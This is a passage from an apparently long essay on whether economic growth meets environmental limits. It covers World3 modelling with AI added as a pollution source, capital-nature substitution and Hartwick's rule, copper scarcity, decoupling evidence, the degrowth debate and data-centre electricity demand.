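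Herrington points out that real prices leave out much of the damage. She cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, most of them indirect, come to 6.4% of world GDP. Delay makes the problem worse, since nobody can charge for a harm that nobody has noticed yet. The economists therefore have the stronger case on metals and fuels, which have owners and prices, while the modellers have it on sinks such as the atmosphere, which anyone may use for free unless a government intervenes.

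### Adding AI to World3

Guliyeva and colleagues asked whether World3-03 could represent large-scale AI computing. In the original model, long-lived pollution comes from industry and farming, and they added data centres as a third source. Their version assigns a share of industrial output to AI and converts it into pollution, using one factor for carbon emissions and another for toxic electronic waste. Both factors decline to a fixed minimum as equipment improves. They changed nothing else, so any difference from the standard run comes from this addition.

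Pollution peaked later and 4% higher than in the standard run. By 2100 it was 45% higher, but that percentage is large partly because pollution in the standard run had by then fallen far below its peak. Humanity's ecological footprint, which in World3 is the land needed for farming, building and absorbing pollution, ended the century 11% larger.

The team concluded that AI can be added to World3 and called the exercise a proof of concept. It is hardly more than that, since adding a source of pollution was bound to raise pollution in the model. Published estimates of computing's footprint can differ by a factor of ten, and the team inferred some of its values from aggregate figures.

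The larger gap is that AI in this version only adds pollution. It has no direct effect on productivity, resource use or land, and it neither saves energy elsewhere nor encourages people to use more. The model therefore cannot show whether AI would cut throughput per unit of output faster than it raised output. Guliyeva and colleagues tried to build a full AI sector but scaled back because a full sector needed too much data. They suggest that future versions include soaring productivity, strict limits on energy use, or a stagnating AI industry.

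A newer model, presented in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), follows energy supply and demand as AI expands, but leaves out population, farming and pollution. It also takes the growth rate of AI's energy demand as given, so shortages or damage elsewhere in the economy cannot slow that growth in the way World3's balancing loops would.

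## Whether capital and invention can replace nature

The economists who objected to World3 believed that people can usually replace whatever becomes scarce. That belief also separates weak from strong sustainability. On the weak view, a country may cut down a forest if it leaves later generations something of equal value, such as factories, schools or knowledge. On the strong view, some of these trades are unacceptable however valuable the replacement.

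Few people hold either view about everything. The economist Robert Solow did much to develop the weak view, but in *Almost Practical Step toward Sustainability* (1992) he agreed that a place like Yosemite deserves protection for its own sake. He thought most resources matter only for what they do. Nobody wants copper ore for itself, so if another metal carries electricity equally well, later generations lose nothing when the ore is gone. Premise 1 therefore has to be tested separately for each service nature provides.

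### How much capital it takes to replace a natural input

Suppose output, Y, depends on made capital, K, such as machines and buildings, and on a natural input, R, such as ore or fuel. Both are measured relative to their present levels, and the weights are only illustrative:

Y = [0.75 × K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.25 × R^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the natural input becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms use about σ% more capital per unit of the natural input. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^0.75 × R^0.25, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function.

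The table gives the capital needed to keep output at its present level as the natural input shrinks, as a multiple of today's capital.

| Natural input left | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.2 | impossible |
| 1% | 1.7 | 4.6 | impossible |
| None | 1.8 | impossible | impossible |

With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the economy can do without the natural input once it has 1.8 times as much capital. With an elasticity of 1, it always needs some of the input, but a tiny amount is enough if there is enough capital. With an elasticity of 0.5, each unit of the input can support only a limited amount of output, however much capital people add. If the input comes from a finite stock, total output over all time is then finite. Solow compared such an economy to a watch that can be wound only once, and said the choice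 was between a short happy life and a longer unhappy one.

Invention can ease the limit even in this last case. If people get 2% more out of each unit of the resource every year, they can use about 2% less each year without losing output, and a stock equal to fifty years of present use will never run out. But the improvement has to continue for ever, and many processes need some minimum amount of the resource, as an aluminium can needs some aluminium.

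The three columns hardly differ when half the input is left, so people who have coped well with mild shortages can't tell from that experience which column applies to them.

### Solow's result and Hartwick's rule

Economists' most hopeful result applies to the middle column. Solow's *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, circulated in 1973 and published in 1974, showed that an economy can keep consumption constant for ever while living off a finite resource it cannot do without. The conditions, set out in *The Hartwick Rule* (Asheim and Buchholz, 2000), are that population and technology stay constant, the elasticity is 1, and capital accounts for a larger share of output than the resource does (here 0.75 against 0.25).

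In *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (1977), the economist John Hartwick set out Hartwick's rule, under which each generation invests all the rents from exhaustible resources in other capital. A resource's rent is its price minus the cost of extracting the last unit. Solow called consuming these rents, rather than mining itself, "the cardinal sin".

An oil country might have capital of 300 and output of 100 a year, of which 25 is rent. If it invests the 25 and consumes the other 75, its capital doubles to 600 in twelve years. By the formula, it can then produce the same 100 with an eighth of the oil. After 36 years it has 1,200 of capital and needs one sixty-fourth of the oil. Oil use falls so quickly that the country's total use, over all time, equals six years' use at the original rate. If the resource's share of output were as large as capital's,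 use would fall too slowly and any stock would run out.

It is hard to believe that six years of oil could support a country for ever, and this result depends heavily on the assumption about elasticity. The example also assumes that machines never wear out. If they lost 5% of their value each year, an investment of 25 would only replace the wear on 500 of capital. The country would then have to consume less or rely on new inventions.

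Following the rule for a few years also does not prove that a country is living within its means, as Asheim and Buchholz show. The rule depends on prices, which depend on how fast people are using the resource. If they are using it too fast, it will be cheap and its rents will be too small to make up for the loss.

Even so, the rule is more demanding than it sounds. In *Capital Accumulation and Resource Depletion*, Hamilton, Ruta and Tajibaeva (2005) calculated how much produced capital countries would have had in 2000 if they had invested all their resource rents since 1970. Nigeria would have had nearly five times as much as it did, and Venezuela nearly four times. No country in their sample whose rents exceeded 15% of GDP had kept to the rule, even though it is the weaker of the two standards. Botswana, whose diamonds were not among the minerals they counted, is the usual example of a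 country that did. Their figures are too high, because the World Bank data do not record the cost of extracting the last unit and because they assume that the extra investment would have been productive, but the gaps are too large for these problems to explain fully.

### Boats without fish

Daly thought the weak view misunderstood what machines do. In Resilience's *What is the limiting factor?* (2012), he argued that capital and natural resources are mostly complements, so that each is of little use without the other and the scarcer one sets the limit. The number of boats once limited the fish catch, and now the number of fish does. Extra cooks and ovens won't make up for missing flour. Capital is also made from natural resources, so a country needs more of those resources to build the capital meant to replace them.

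This argument is right about material that ends up in the product. It is less convincing about energy and water, because people waste so much of both. Capital can replace fuel through insulation and water through drip irrigation, at least until little waste is left to cut. Daly also accepted that one natural resource can often replace another, which is how most mineral shortages have ended.

Nordhaus and James Tobin remarked in 1972 that standard growth theory treats capital as a near-perfect substitute for land and resources. Daly made another argument in response, asking why, if it were, anyone had bothered to accumulate capital when nature had already provided the equivalent. That doesn't follow, since people may build up one of two substitutes simply because they cannot get more of the other. And Solow's result needs an elasticity of 1, which is far from perfect substitution.

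Hartwick's rule still has some use when capital and nature are complements, but complementarity changes what counts as a good investment. Asheim and Buchholz describe a model in which machines can only harvest a natural stock that regrows. They borrow the economist Richard Norgaard's analogy that a society living off a forest may do more for its descendants by letting the trees grow than by collecting saws. Daly similarly advised investing in whatever is limiting.

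### How markets get past a shortage

Since at least the 1860s, people have predicted that one mineral or another would run out, and they have nearly always been wrong. In 1909 the U.S. Geological Survey forecast that American oil output would reach zero in about 1935, but in 2024 output reached a record 4.8 billion barrels. Crawford, in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, traces many such errors to a misreading of "proven reserves", which are only the deposits that companies have already found and can extract at a profit with current methods and prices.

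When a mineral becomes scarce, its rising price leads people to use less of it and switch to other materials, responses that World3 left out. It also encourages companies to look for new deposits and inventors to look for new substitutes. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, and the search for a substitute for ivory helped create the plastics industry. Crawford concludes that resources are products of knowledge, since ore is useless to people who cannot smelt it.

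The best-known test of this reasoning was a bet between the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to keep making raw materials cheaper, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make them more expensive. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth of each of five metals (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten). Simon would pay the group any inflation-adjusted rise in the cost of those quantities over the next ten years, and the group would pay him any fall.

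World population grew by a fifth over the decade, but the metals cost $1,003.93 at the end of it, less than the about $1,580 needed to keep up with inflation. According to Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07.

Simon was partly lucky in his dates. Between 2000 and 2010 the price of copper roughly quadrupled and the prices of the other four metals also rose steeply, so Ehrlich would easily have won a bet on that decade. Crawford points out that copper's price has been mostly flat since 1900. When a price swings widely around a flat trend, the outcome of a ten-year bet depends a good deal on when it starts. But a flat trend over a century of rapidly growing demand is much closer to what Simon expected than to what Ehrlich did.

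Tupy and Pooley measure scarcity by "time prices", or how long someone has to work to buy a thing. If a kilogram of copper costs $10 and an hour's work pays $20, its time price is 30 minutes. If copper then rises to $12 and pay to $30, the time price falls to 24 minutes. By this measure, they find that resources have become more plentiful even as population has grown, which they call superabundance.

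Time prices are a sensible measure of whether people can afford more, but a poor measure of whether nature is running short, because they fall whenever pay rises faster than the price. In the example, copper's money price has risen by a fifth, yet by its time price copper is a fifth more affordable. The ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, replying to Tupy and Pooley, doubts that any kind of price can show whether nature is running short, because prices reflect what investors believe about the future and, as Herrington also noted, leave out much of the environmental damage. He grants that Ehrlich was wrong about shortages but thinks the point is out of date because "the problem now is not scarcity, but damage."

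### Copper

Copper is a hard test for the optimists, because its ores are getting worse. In 1900 miners typically worked ore that was about 2% copper. Today it is about 0.5%, so they must dig and crush four times as much ore for each tonne of metal. For most of that time, mining became more efficient about as fast as the ore became poorer. More recently, efficiency gains have begun to fall behind. In Chile, ore grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, and the mines' energy use rose by 46%.

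People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use in wires, pipes and machines. An economy twice the size, built in the same way, would therefore need about 800 million tonnes more. If the ore contains half as much copper, producing each tonne means processing twice as much rock, which takes roughly twice as much equipment.

| Size of the economy | Further copper needed (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne, compared with today |
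|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful. Geologists estimate that the world has 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes of copper, including undiscovered deposits, and an economy ten times larger would need more than that. Meeting that demand would also bring miners close to what the geologist Brian Skinner described in 1976 as a mineralogical barrier. Above a grade of about 0.1%, copper forms its own grains, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. Below that, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

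Long before then, most users would have switched to aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger and heavier, which is a problem in cars but hardly matters in factories. The main cost is electricity, since smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours. Mining of all kinds accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain behind new investment, so even tripling copper's capital cost would barely slow a fast-growing economy.

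Some modellers see copper as a tighter limit. In *Energy, Technology, and Economic Growth*, van Knippenberg (2025) treats capital and energy as perfect complements, makes clean energy depend on copper, and finds that clean energy production levels off. In an earlier model by Chazel and colleagues, it levels off within the coming century even if all copper is recycled. Any model in which clean energy requires copper and the stock of copper is fixed will produce a ceiling, and van Knippenberg finds that the ceiling's height and timing depend on assumptions about technology. Replacing copper with aluminium in the wires would raise the ceiling considerably.

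A shortage lasting some years is more plausible. Van Knippenberg distinguishes physical scarcity, when the ground holds too little, from economic scarcity, when mines cannot meet demand. The International Energy Agency expects demand for copper to exceed supply within about ten years, although copper is fairly abundant in the crust. An economy that doubled every year or two would constantly face economic scarcity, because it would need new mines faster than anyone has ever opened them.

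### Nature without a price

A rise in price is the first step in relieving a copper shortage, but much of nature has no price. *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, a chapter of the Dasgupta Review, which the economist Partha Dasgupta led for the British Treasury, gives three reasons why markets handle living systems badly. Fish, water and air move, so they are hard to own. Ecosystems can change abruptly when pressure on them rises a little. Their failure also hurts many people at once, which makes the risk hard to insure.

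Higher prices and invention help copper users cope with scarcity, but they can do harm where nature is free to take. A higher price for a scarce ocean fish makes it worthwhile to chase the last of them. The Dasgupta Review attributes much of the post-war progress in sonar and fishing gear to the fact that fisheries beyond national waters cost nothing to use, which gave inventors more reason to find fish faster than to conserve them. Governments make matters worse by subsidising the use of nature by about $4 to 6 trillion a year, according to the Royal Society's *The Economics of Biodiversity*. When Crawford looked for resources that people really had used up, the examples were all living things: the large animals that prehistoric hunters wiped out, and silphium, a plant prized by the Romans.

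Charging for damage would help most where the damaging activity has a substitute. Chemists could replace CFCs and solar farms can replace coal plants, but nobody can replace the ozone layer or a stable climate. Premise 1 is about the natural system, so it can be true even when the activity that threatens the system is easy to give up. Defenders of growth who point to solar power are disputing premise 4 rather than premise 1.

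Ecosystems have few substitutes, and those are partial. A treatment plant can clean water as a wetland does, but it will not also store carbon, reduce flooding and shelter birds. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a set of miniature ecosystems under glass in Arizona. Its builders had money, good engineers and natural ecosystems to copy, but the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in.

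Dasgupta explains why partial substitutes fall short. Ecosystems supply goods, such as food and timber, and maintenance services, such as pollinating crops, renewing soil and regulating the climate. People have increased the supply of goods in ways that weaken the maintenance services, mainly by turning forest and grassland into farms. These services are complements, so degrading one far enough eventually weakens the rest, and without them there would be no goods.

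The Dasgupta Review sums up the position in what it calls the Impact Inequality:

N × y / α > G(S)

Here N is population and y is output per person, so N × y is world output. The symbol α measures how efficiently people turn nature's goods and services into output, and G is the rate at which the biosphere regenerates, which depends on its remaining stock, S. The left side is humanity's demand. By the estimate the Review uses, this demand is 1.6 to 1.7 times the right side, and the difference depletes the stock. The Review calls adding up the whole biosphere in a single figure a "heroic (read impossible!)" feat, so the estimate is very rough.

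The Review concludes from this that world output cannot grow forever. That conclusion holds only if α has a ceiling, meaning that every dollar of output requires at least some minimum amount of nature. Without a ceiling, output could keep rising as long as α rose just as fast. A ceiling is very plausible for food and buildings. It is harder to show for a symphony or a piece of software, although the people who make them need food. Even if the ceiling exists, nobody knows whether the economy is close to it.

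Solow was more cautious about the environment than his theory of mining might suggest. He said that clean air or a living river should not be priced at zero just because it is hard to price. He also accepted, following the economist Karl-Göran Mäler, that governments would have to keep judging their use of the environment by physical measurements, which now include planetary boundaries.

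## Whether output can grow while environmental damage falls

The third premise of the case for limits is that economic throughput causes environmental damage. This is hard to deny if technology stays the same, since a steelworks that makes twice as much steel in the same way does about twice the damage. People disagree about whether output can keep growing while the damage falls, which researchers call absolute decoupling. In relative decoupling, damage still grows, but more slowly than output.

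### How fast damage per unit must fall

Most of the debate starts from an identity that Paul Ehrlich, who later lost the bet on metals, developed with John Holdren in the early 1970s:

impact = population × output per person × impact per unit of output

The first two factors together make up total output, as in the Dasgupta Review's inequality. If output grows at a yearly rate g and impact per unit of output falls at a yearly rate d, total impact is multiplied each year by (1 + g) × (1 − d). When output grows by 3% a year and impact per unit falls by 2%, total impact still rises by 0.9% a year, which is relative decoupling. If impact per unit falls by 5% instead, total impact falls by about 2% a year, which is absolute decoupling.

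To cut some kind of environmental damage to a tenth of its present level in 25 years, a society has to reduce it by 8.8% a year. If output is growing, damage per unit of output has to fall faster than that.

| Yearly growth of output | Output after 25 years | Yearly fall needed in impact per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 8.8% |
| 3% | 2.1 times | 11.5% |
| 30% | 706 times | 30% |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 34 million times | 54% |

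Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output have fallen far more slowly. *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) reports that world output grew by 3.5% a year from 1960 to 2014 and CO2 emissions from fossil fuels by 2.5%. Emissions per unit of output therefore fell by about 1% a year. Between 2000 and 2014 they did not fall, because output and emissions both grew by 2.8% a year. They have fallen faster since. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that total CO2 emissions, including those from clearing land, grew by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. World output grew by a little under 3% a year, so emissions per unit fell by roughly 2.5% a year.

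Individual countries have done better. Vogel and Hickel (2023) calculated in *Is green growth happening?* that the United Kingdom's CO2 emissions per unit of output fell by 5.3% a year from 2013 to 2019. Because the economy was growing, total emissions fell by only 3.1% a year. At that rate, cutting them to a tenth would take 73 years. With flat output and the same improvement per unit, it would take 42 years. Growth therefore adds 31 years, but Britain would miss a 25-year deadline even without it.

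Some pollutants have fallen much faster. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, dropped by more than 90% between 1990 and 2020 while real GDP nearly doubled. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 10% a year, close to the 11.5% in the table. Congress had capped emissions from power stations, and the stations could fit scrubbers or burn cleaner fuel. So a rich country can cut one kind of damage by 90% in about thirty years while its economy grows, at least where cheap remedies exist and the law requires them.

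The large annual percentage cuts in damage per unit of output that very fast growth requires are partly an effect of dilution. If an economy grows by 30% in a year and everything it adds is perfectly clean, damage per unit falls by 23% even if the old equipment is no cleaner. Owners could then cut total damage to a tenth in 25 years by retiring 8.8% of the remaining old equipment each year, whatever the rate of growth. But even slight damage from the new equipment would prevent this. After 25 years of 30% growth, output is 706 times as large, so new equipment that does 1% as much damage per unit as today's would leave total damage at about seven times its current level. Very fast growth is therefore compatible with falling damage only for kinds of damage that people can bring almost to zero per unit of output.

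### Carbon dioxide

CO2 may be one of those kinds, because solar, wind and nuclear power can replace fossil fuels in most uses. The Global Carbon Project counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil CO2 emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. It counts 59 for 2019 to 2025, though not all of those trends are statistically significant. *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, by the British climate think tank ECIU, counts 43 countries, producing more than 46% of world GDP, that achieved absolute decoupling between 2015 and 2023, up from 32.

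The Global Carbon Project's count uses territorial emissions, those released inside a country's borders. A country can lower them by closing its steelworks and importing steel instead. Consumption-based accounts avoid this problem by assigning the emissions from making a product to the country that finally uses it. In France, territorial greenhouse gas emissions were 72% of the consumption-based total in 2023.

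Timothée Parrique, an economist who advocates degrowth, used this difference in *A response to Corinne Le Quéré* to attack the count of 59, which came from research Le Quéré led. He found separate consumption data for 35 of the 59 countries and looked at all greenhouse gases from 2019 to 2024. In nine of these countries, consumption-based emissions rose while emissions at home fell. The rise was 24% in Luxembourg, 8% in Belgium, 3% in Australia and 1% in Switzerland. The count of 59 is therefore too high, but the other 26 of the 35 pass this stricter test, so moving factories abroad cannot explain most of the decoupling.

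Recessions can also make decoupling look better than it is. Romania's emissions halved when its communist regime collapsed. In *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, Parrique writes that this "looks more like degrowth than green growth". To exclude such cases, Vogel and Hickel counted only countries whose GDP grew in every year from 2013 to 2019 and whose consumption-based CO2 kept falling. Of the 36 industrialised countries they checked, 11 qualified, including Germany, France, Canada and the UK.

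For the world as a whole, the two kinds of account agree, because every import is another country's export. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by about 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The uncertainty ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), and most of the projected drop comes from oil, which the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made scarce. Emissions from coal still rose. Adding deforestation and peat fires brings the total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

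The underlying trend is clearer in 2025, which had no oil shock. Emissions from power stations fell by 0.9% that year, but total fossil and industrial CO2 emissions rose by 0.7% (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, 2026). Emissions of all greenhouse gases also rose by 0.7%, to a record 54 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (Pollution Online, *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025*, 2026). So the world as a whole has not reached absolute decoupling, although dozens of countries have.

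China could change that, because it produces 32% of global fossil emissions. Its CO2 emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024, while solar power, electric vehicles and other clean technologies accounted for more than a third of its economic growth in 2025, as Zemo's *Clean energy now key driver of growth in China* (2026) reports. India's emissions, however, are set to rise by 4.4% in 2026.

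### Materials, energy and land

The trend is worse for materials. According to the UN Environment Programme, people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of biomass, fuel, ore, sand and gravel in 1970 and more than 100 billion in 2024. World output grew somewhat faster, so material use per unit of output fell, but by less than 1% a year.

Haberl and colleagues give the fullest account of the earlier research. They collected 11,609 references on output and resource use or emissions, published up to June 2019, and kept 835 studies after removing duplicates and irrelevant work. Relative decoupling, in which material use grows more slowly than output, was common, but absolute reductions generally occurred only when growth was very slow or negative. After 2000, the world's use of materials grew about as fast as its GDP, partly because industrialising countries such as China were building so much.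 Vogel and Hickel also see little evidence that rich countries are cutting their material footprints, which measure the materials used to supply what a country consumes, fast enough.

Tonnes are a crude measure of harm, however. A tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of coal, and a country that builds a railway to replace car journeys will use more gravel for some years. Haberl and colleagues therefore distinguish between resource decoupling and impact decoupling. A filter on a chimney, for example, reduces pollution without reducing the fuel burned. The figures on materials are strong evidence that growth still requires a lot of material, but weaker evidence about how much damage its use must cause.

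Output has grown faster than the use of primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature. It has not clearly grown faster than the use of useful exergy, the part of the energy that does work in a motor, furnace or lamp. Exergy measures the quality of energy by how much work it can do. A kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a full kilowatt-hour of work, while the same amount of heat at 80°C, in surroundings at 20°C, can do only 0.17. The studies that Haberl and colleagues reviewed suggest that economies saved primary energy mainly by converting it to work more efficiently, and that these gains have slowed since the 1970s. Conversion efficiency cannot exceed 100%, so if output depends on useful work, growth will eventually need more energy. Clean energy could meet that need without adding CO2, but it also takes land and materials.

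The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that farmers now grow about 50% more than in 2000 on slightly less land. Cropland has expanded, but pasture has shrunk by more. Forest clearing has also slowed. CO2 from land use averaged 4.9 billion tonnes a year from 2016 to 2025, about 21% less than in the decade before. But permanent deforestation still releases about 3.8 billion tonnes a year, and new forests absorb only about half that amount.

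A slower rate of loss is less reassuring for biodiversity than for most other kinds of environmental damage, because the losses accumulate. If clearing falls by a third, the forest still shrinks every year, and replanting trees doesn't bring back an extinct species. Biodiversity also has no single unit like the tonne of CO2, so it is hard to say how much of the damage a country's consumption causes, let alone whether that damage is falling relative to output. There is no good evidence of absolute decoupling for biodiversity loss.

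Parrique (2025), in *A response to the Financial Times*, compares the problem to a Rubik's Cube, where all the colours have to be solved together. The comparison is fair for the seven environmental pressures that have crossed their planetary boundaries, and most published successes concern only one of these. It is too strict for pressures still within their boundaries, such as aerosols, because those do not have to fall.

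### Is decoupling too slow?

Post-growth authors think output is decoupling from environmental damage too slowly to keep growing economies within planetary boundaries. In *Post-growth* (2025), Kallis, Hickel and colleagues propose wellbeing within those boundaries as the goal instead of growth. Kallis and Hickel's short account of that review, *50 years after the limits to growth report*, says that everyone could have a decent standard of living with a fraction of today's throughput and output. O'Neill and colleagues note that post-growth writers also argue that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

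Vogel and Hickel make the best-known numerical case that growing economies are cutting emissions too slowly. They took the carbon budget that gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, divided it among countries by population, and compared each country's progress with its share. In the 11 countries they counted as successful, output had grown while emissions fell by an average of 1.6% a year, with a range from 0.8% to 4.0%. To stay within their shares, these countries would have needed to be cutting emissions by 30% a year by 2025. At the rates they had achieved, a 95% cut would take 223 years on average, and they would emit 27 times their shares in that time.

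These figures show convincingly that rich countries are not meeting the 1.5°C target fairly. They are much weaker evidence about growth, because the target is now so demanding that growth hardly affects the result. The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, slightly more than the 130 billion used earlier to compare national shares. To stay within it, the world would have to cut emissions by about 22% a year, starting immediately. Emissions per unit of output would have to fall by 22% a year with no growth, or by 25% with 3% growth. No large economy has come near either rate. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) calls the 1.5°C goal no longer plausible.

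Growth matters more under a looser target. For 1.7°C, Vogel and Hickel found that the 11 countries would have had to cut emissions per unit of output almost four times as fast by 2025, and five times as fast by 2030. The best performers could perhaps manage that, and slower growth would help them.

Vogel and Hickel would also reject a calculation that simply sets growth to zero, because they propose cutting back SUVs, flights, industrial meat and fast fashion while expanding public transport and insulation, which would also lower emissions per unit of output. They cite a scenario in which 30 European countries cut their energy use by 55% by 2050, about half of it through consuming less. That reduction averages a little under 3% a year, which would usefully add to cleaner technology but is far too small to replace it. They concede that even ambitious cuts in demand might not keep Belgium or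 the United States within their shares, because those countries had already used most of their shares.

Supporters of green growth answer that past rates reflect weak policy. Most governments have charged little or nothing for carbon, and many have subsidised it, so slow progress was to be expected. This is a good reply to Haberl and colleagues, who concluded that observed rates of decoupling cannot deliver large, rapid cuts. Their review covers only changes up to 2019, before solar power and electric cars had grown large enough to affect the world totals. Haberl and colleagues also recommended strictly enforced limits on emissions and resource use, alongside policies to reduce demand. A limit of that kind brought down sulphur dioxide.

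A constant annual percentage fall in emissions is also a poor description of how one technology replaces another. If a country swaps its dirty power stations for clean ones at an even pace over twenty years, emissions per unit of electricity fall by 5% in the first year, 9% in the tenth and 50% in the nineteenth. Extrapolating from the first few years would greatly underestimate later reductions. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and none after September 2024. But CO2 accumulates, so emissions in the slow early years count just as much as later ones. Aircraft, cement and cattle are also harder to replace than coal plants.

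The newest data partly support both sides. Le Quéré and colleagues found that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. If clean technology expanded 50% faster, it would offset all of them, and emissions would level off. Le Quéré thinks a further acceleration "could turn the tide on global emissions within a few years". But if energy demand grew twice as fast and clean technology kept its present pace, it would offset only a third. *Can we really have green growth?*, from CUSP, a British research centre sympathetic to post-growth, welcomes the trends but finds them "not good enough", which is accurate so far.

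### The quality of the degrowth research

Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth in 2024 and judged almost 90% of them to be opinion rather than analysis. Few used data, and fewer used formal models. Those with data tended to rely on small samples or unrepresentative cases. Most of the 561 studies offered policy advice without evaluating it. Among the few that examined public support, a majority found degrowth politically infeasible. Van den Bergh himself favours "agrowth", which means ignoring GDP and adopting good environmental policies whether it rises or falls.

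Parrique's *A response to Savin and van den Bergh* (2024), subtitled "Ceci n'est pas degrowth" ("this is not degrowth"), disputes their account of degrowth research. Other post-growth researchers can cite the ecological macroeconomic models reviewed by Kallis and colleagues, which test policies for economies that don't grow. Kallis and Hickel say that post-growth scenarios produce better climate and social outcomes than growth "under certain conditions".

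Savin and van den Bergh's criticism applies to the claim that a planned end to growth would do better, not to the evidence on decoupling, which comes from ordinary national statistics. Even if Vogel and Hickel show that growing economies are cutting emissions too slowly, that does not establish that an economy without growth would cut them fast enough, or that voters would accept it.

### What would settle it

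Parrique has proposed five requirements for truly green growth, which Truthdig's *5 Steps No One is Taking Toward Green Growth* reprints. Decoupling must be absolute, cover all environmental pressures, include them wherever they occur, happen fast enough, and be permanent. No country has met these requirements. But no finite record could show that decoupling is permanent, so the requirements need dates and numbers before anyone can use them as a test.

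World CO2 emissions could provide a usable test within a few years. Glen Peters of the Global Carbon Project says that a one-year drop is not a peak "unless it is driven by structural change". If emissions fell for five years running, with normal growth and no oil shock, and coal fell too, it would be hard to argue that growth prevents absolute decoupling. If clean technology still offset only two-thirds of new demand by then, despite cheap solar panels and batteries, the post-growth case would be much stronger. Material use will take longer to judge, and the most telling evidence would be a rich country whose material footprint fell for a decade while its economy grew, without a housing slump to explain the fall.

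The post-growth claim needs its own test, which no country has deliberately run. Recessions are a poor substitute because they cut investment in clean energy and cause unemployment, which post-growth policies aim to avoid. In a better test, a rich country would deliberately hold its output roughly level for ten years by shortening working hours and reducing high-carbon consumption. Researchers could then see whether its emissions fell faster than those of similar countries that kept growing, and whether its people voted to continue.

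## How AI changes resource use: direct demand, savings and rebound

Whether clean technology brings emissions down could depend on how fast energy demand grows, and AI can raise or lower that demand. Data centres use electricity, water and metals, but the software they run can help factories and power grids use less. AI can also make goods and services cheaper, which leads people to buy more of them. Data centres get most of the attention because their electricity use is the easiest effect to measure, but the other effects are probably larger.

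### Electricity for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total. In 2025 it forecast that they would use about 945 TWh by 2030. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% and in line with the agency's projection, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). That was 1.7% of world electricity use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh for 2025.

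| Data-centre electricity use (TWh) | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 415 | 485 | 945 |
| United States | 183 | 224 | 426 |
| China | 102 | 117 | 277 |
| Europe | 68 | 72 | 114 |

Data centres' electricity use would reach the IEA's central forecast for 2030 if it grew by an average of 14% a year from 2025. If it kept growing at 17%, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, more than in the highest of the IEA's four scenarios. The largest technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026, from more than $400 billion the year before, but the IEA left its central forecast almost unchanged because builders are short of memory chips, transformers and grid connections. It expects those shortages to ease after 2030, and its scenarios for 2035 range from about 940 to 1,640 TWh.

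Even the current electricity use of data centres is uncertain, because the IEA has to estimate it from server shipments. For the United States in 2023, the IEA estimates 154 TWh, while the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated 176 TWh. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI's wider effects on energy, uses the higher figure.

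World electricity use grew by 3% (roughly 830 TWh) in 2025, and data centres accounted for about 70 TWh of that. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes nearly 45% of the increase to buildings, a category that includes air conditioners, heat pumps and appliances as well as data centres. The strain is mostly local. In some states and cities, data centres use 20 to 30% of the electricity. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked to connect projects totalling 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 gigawatts.

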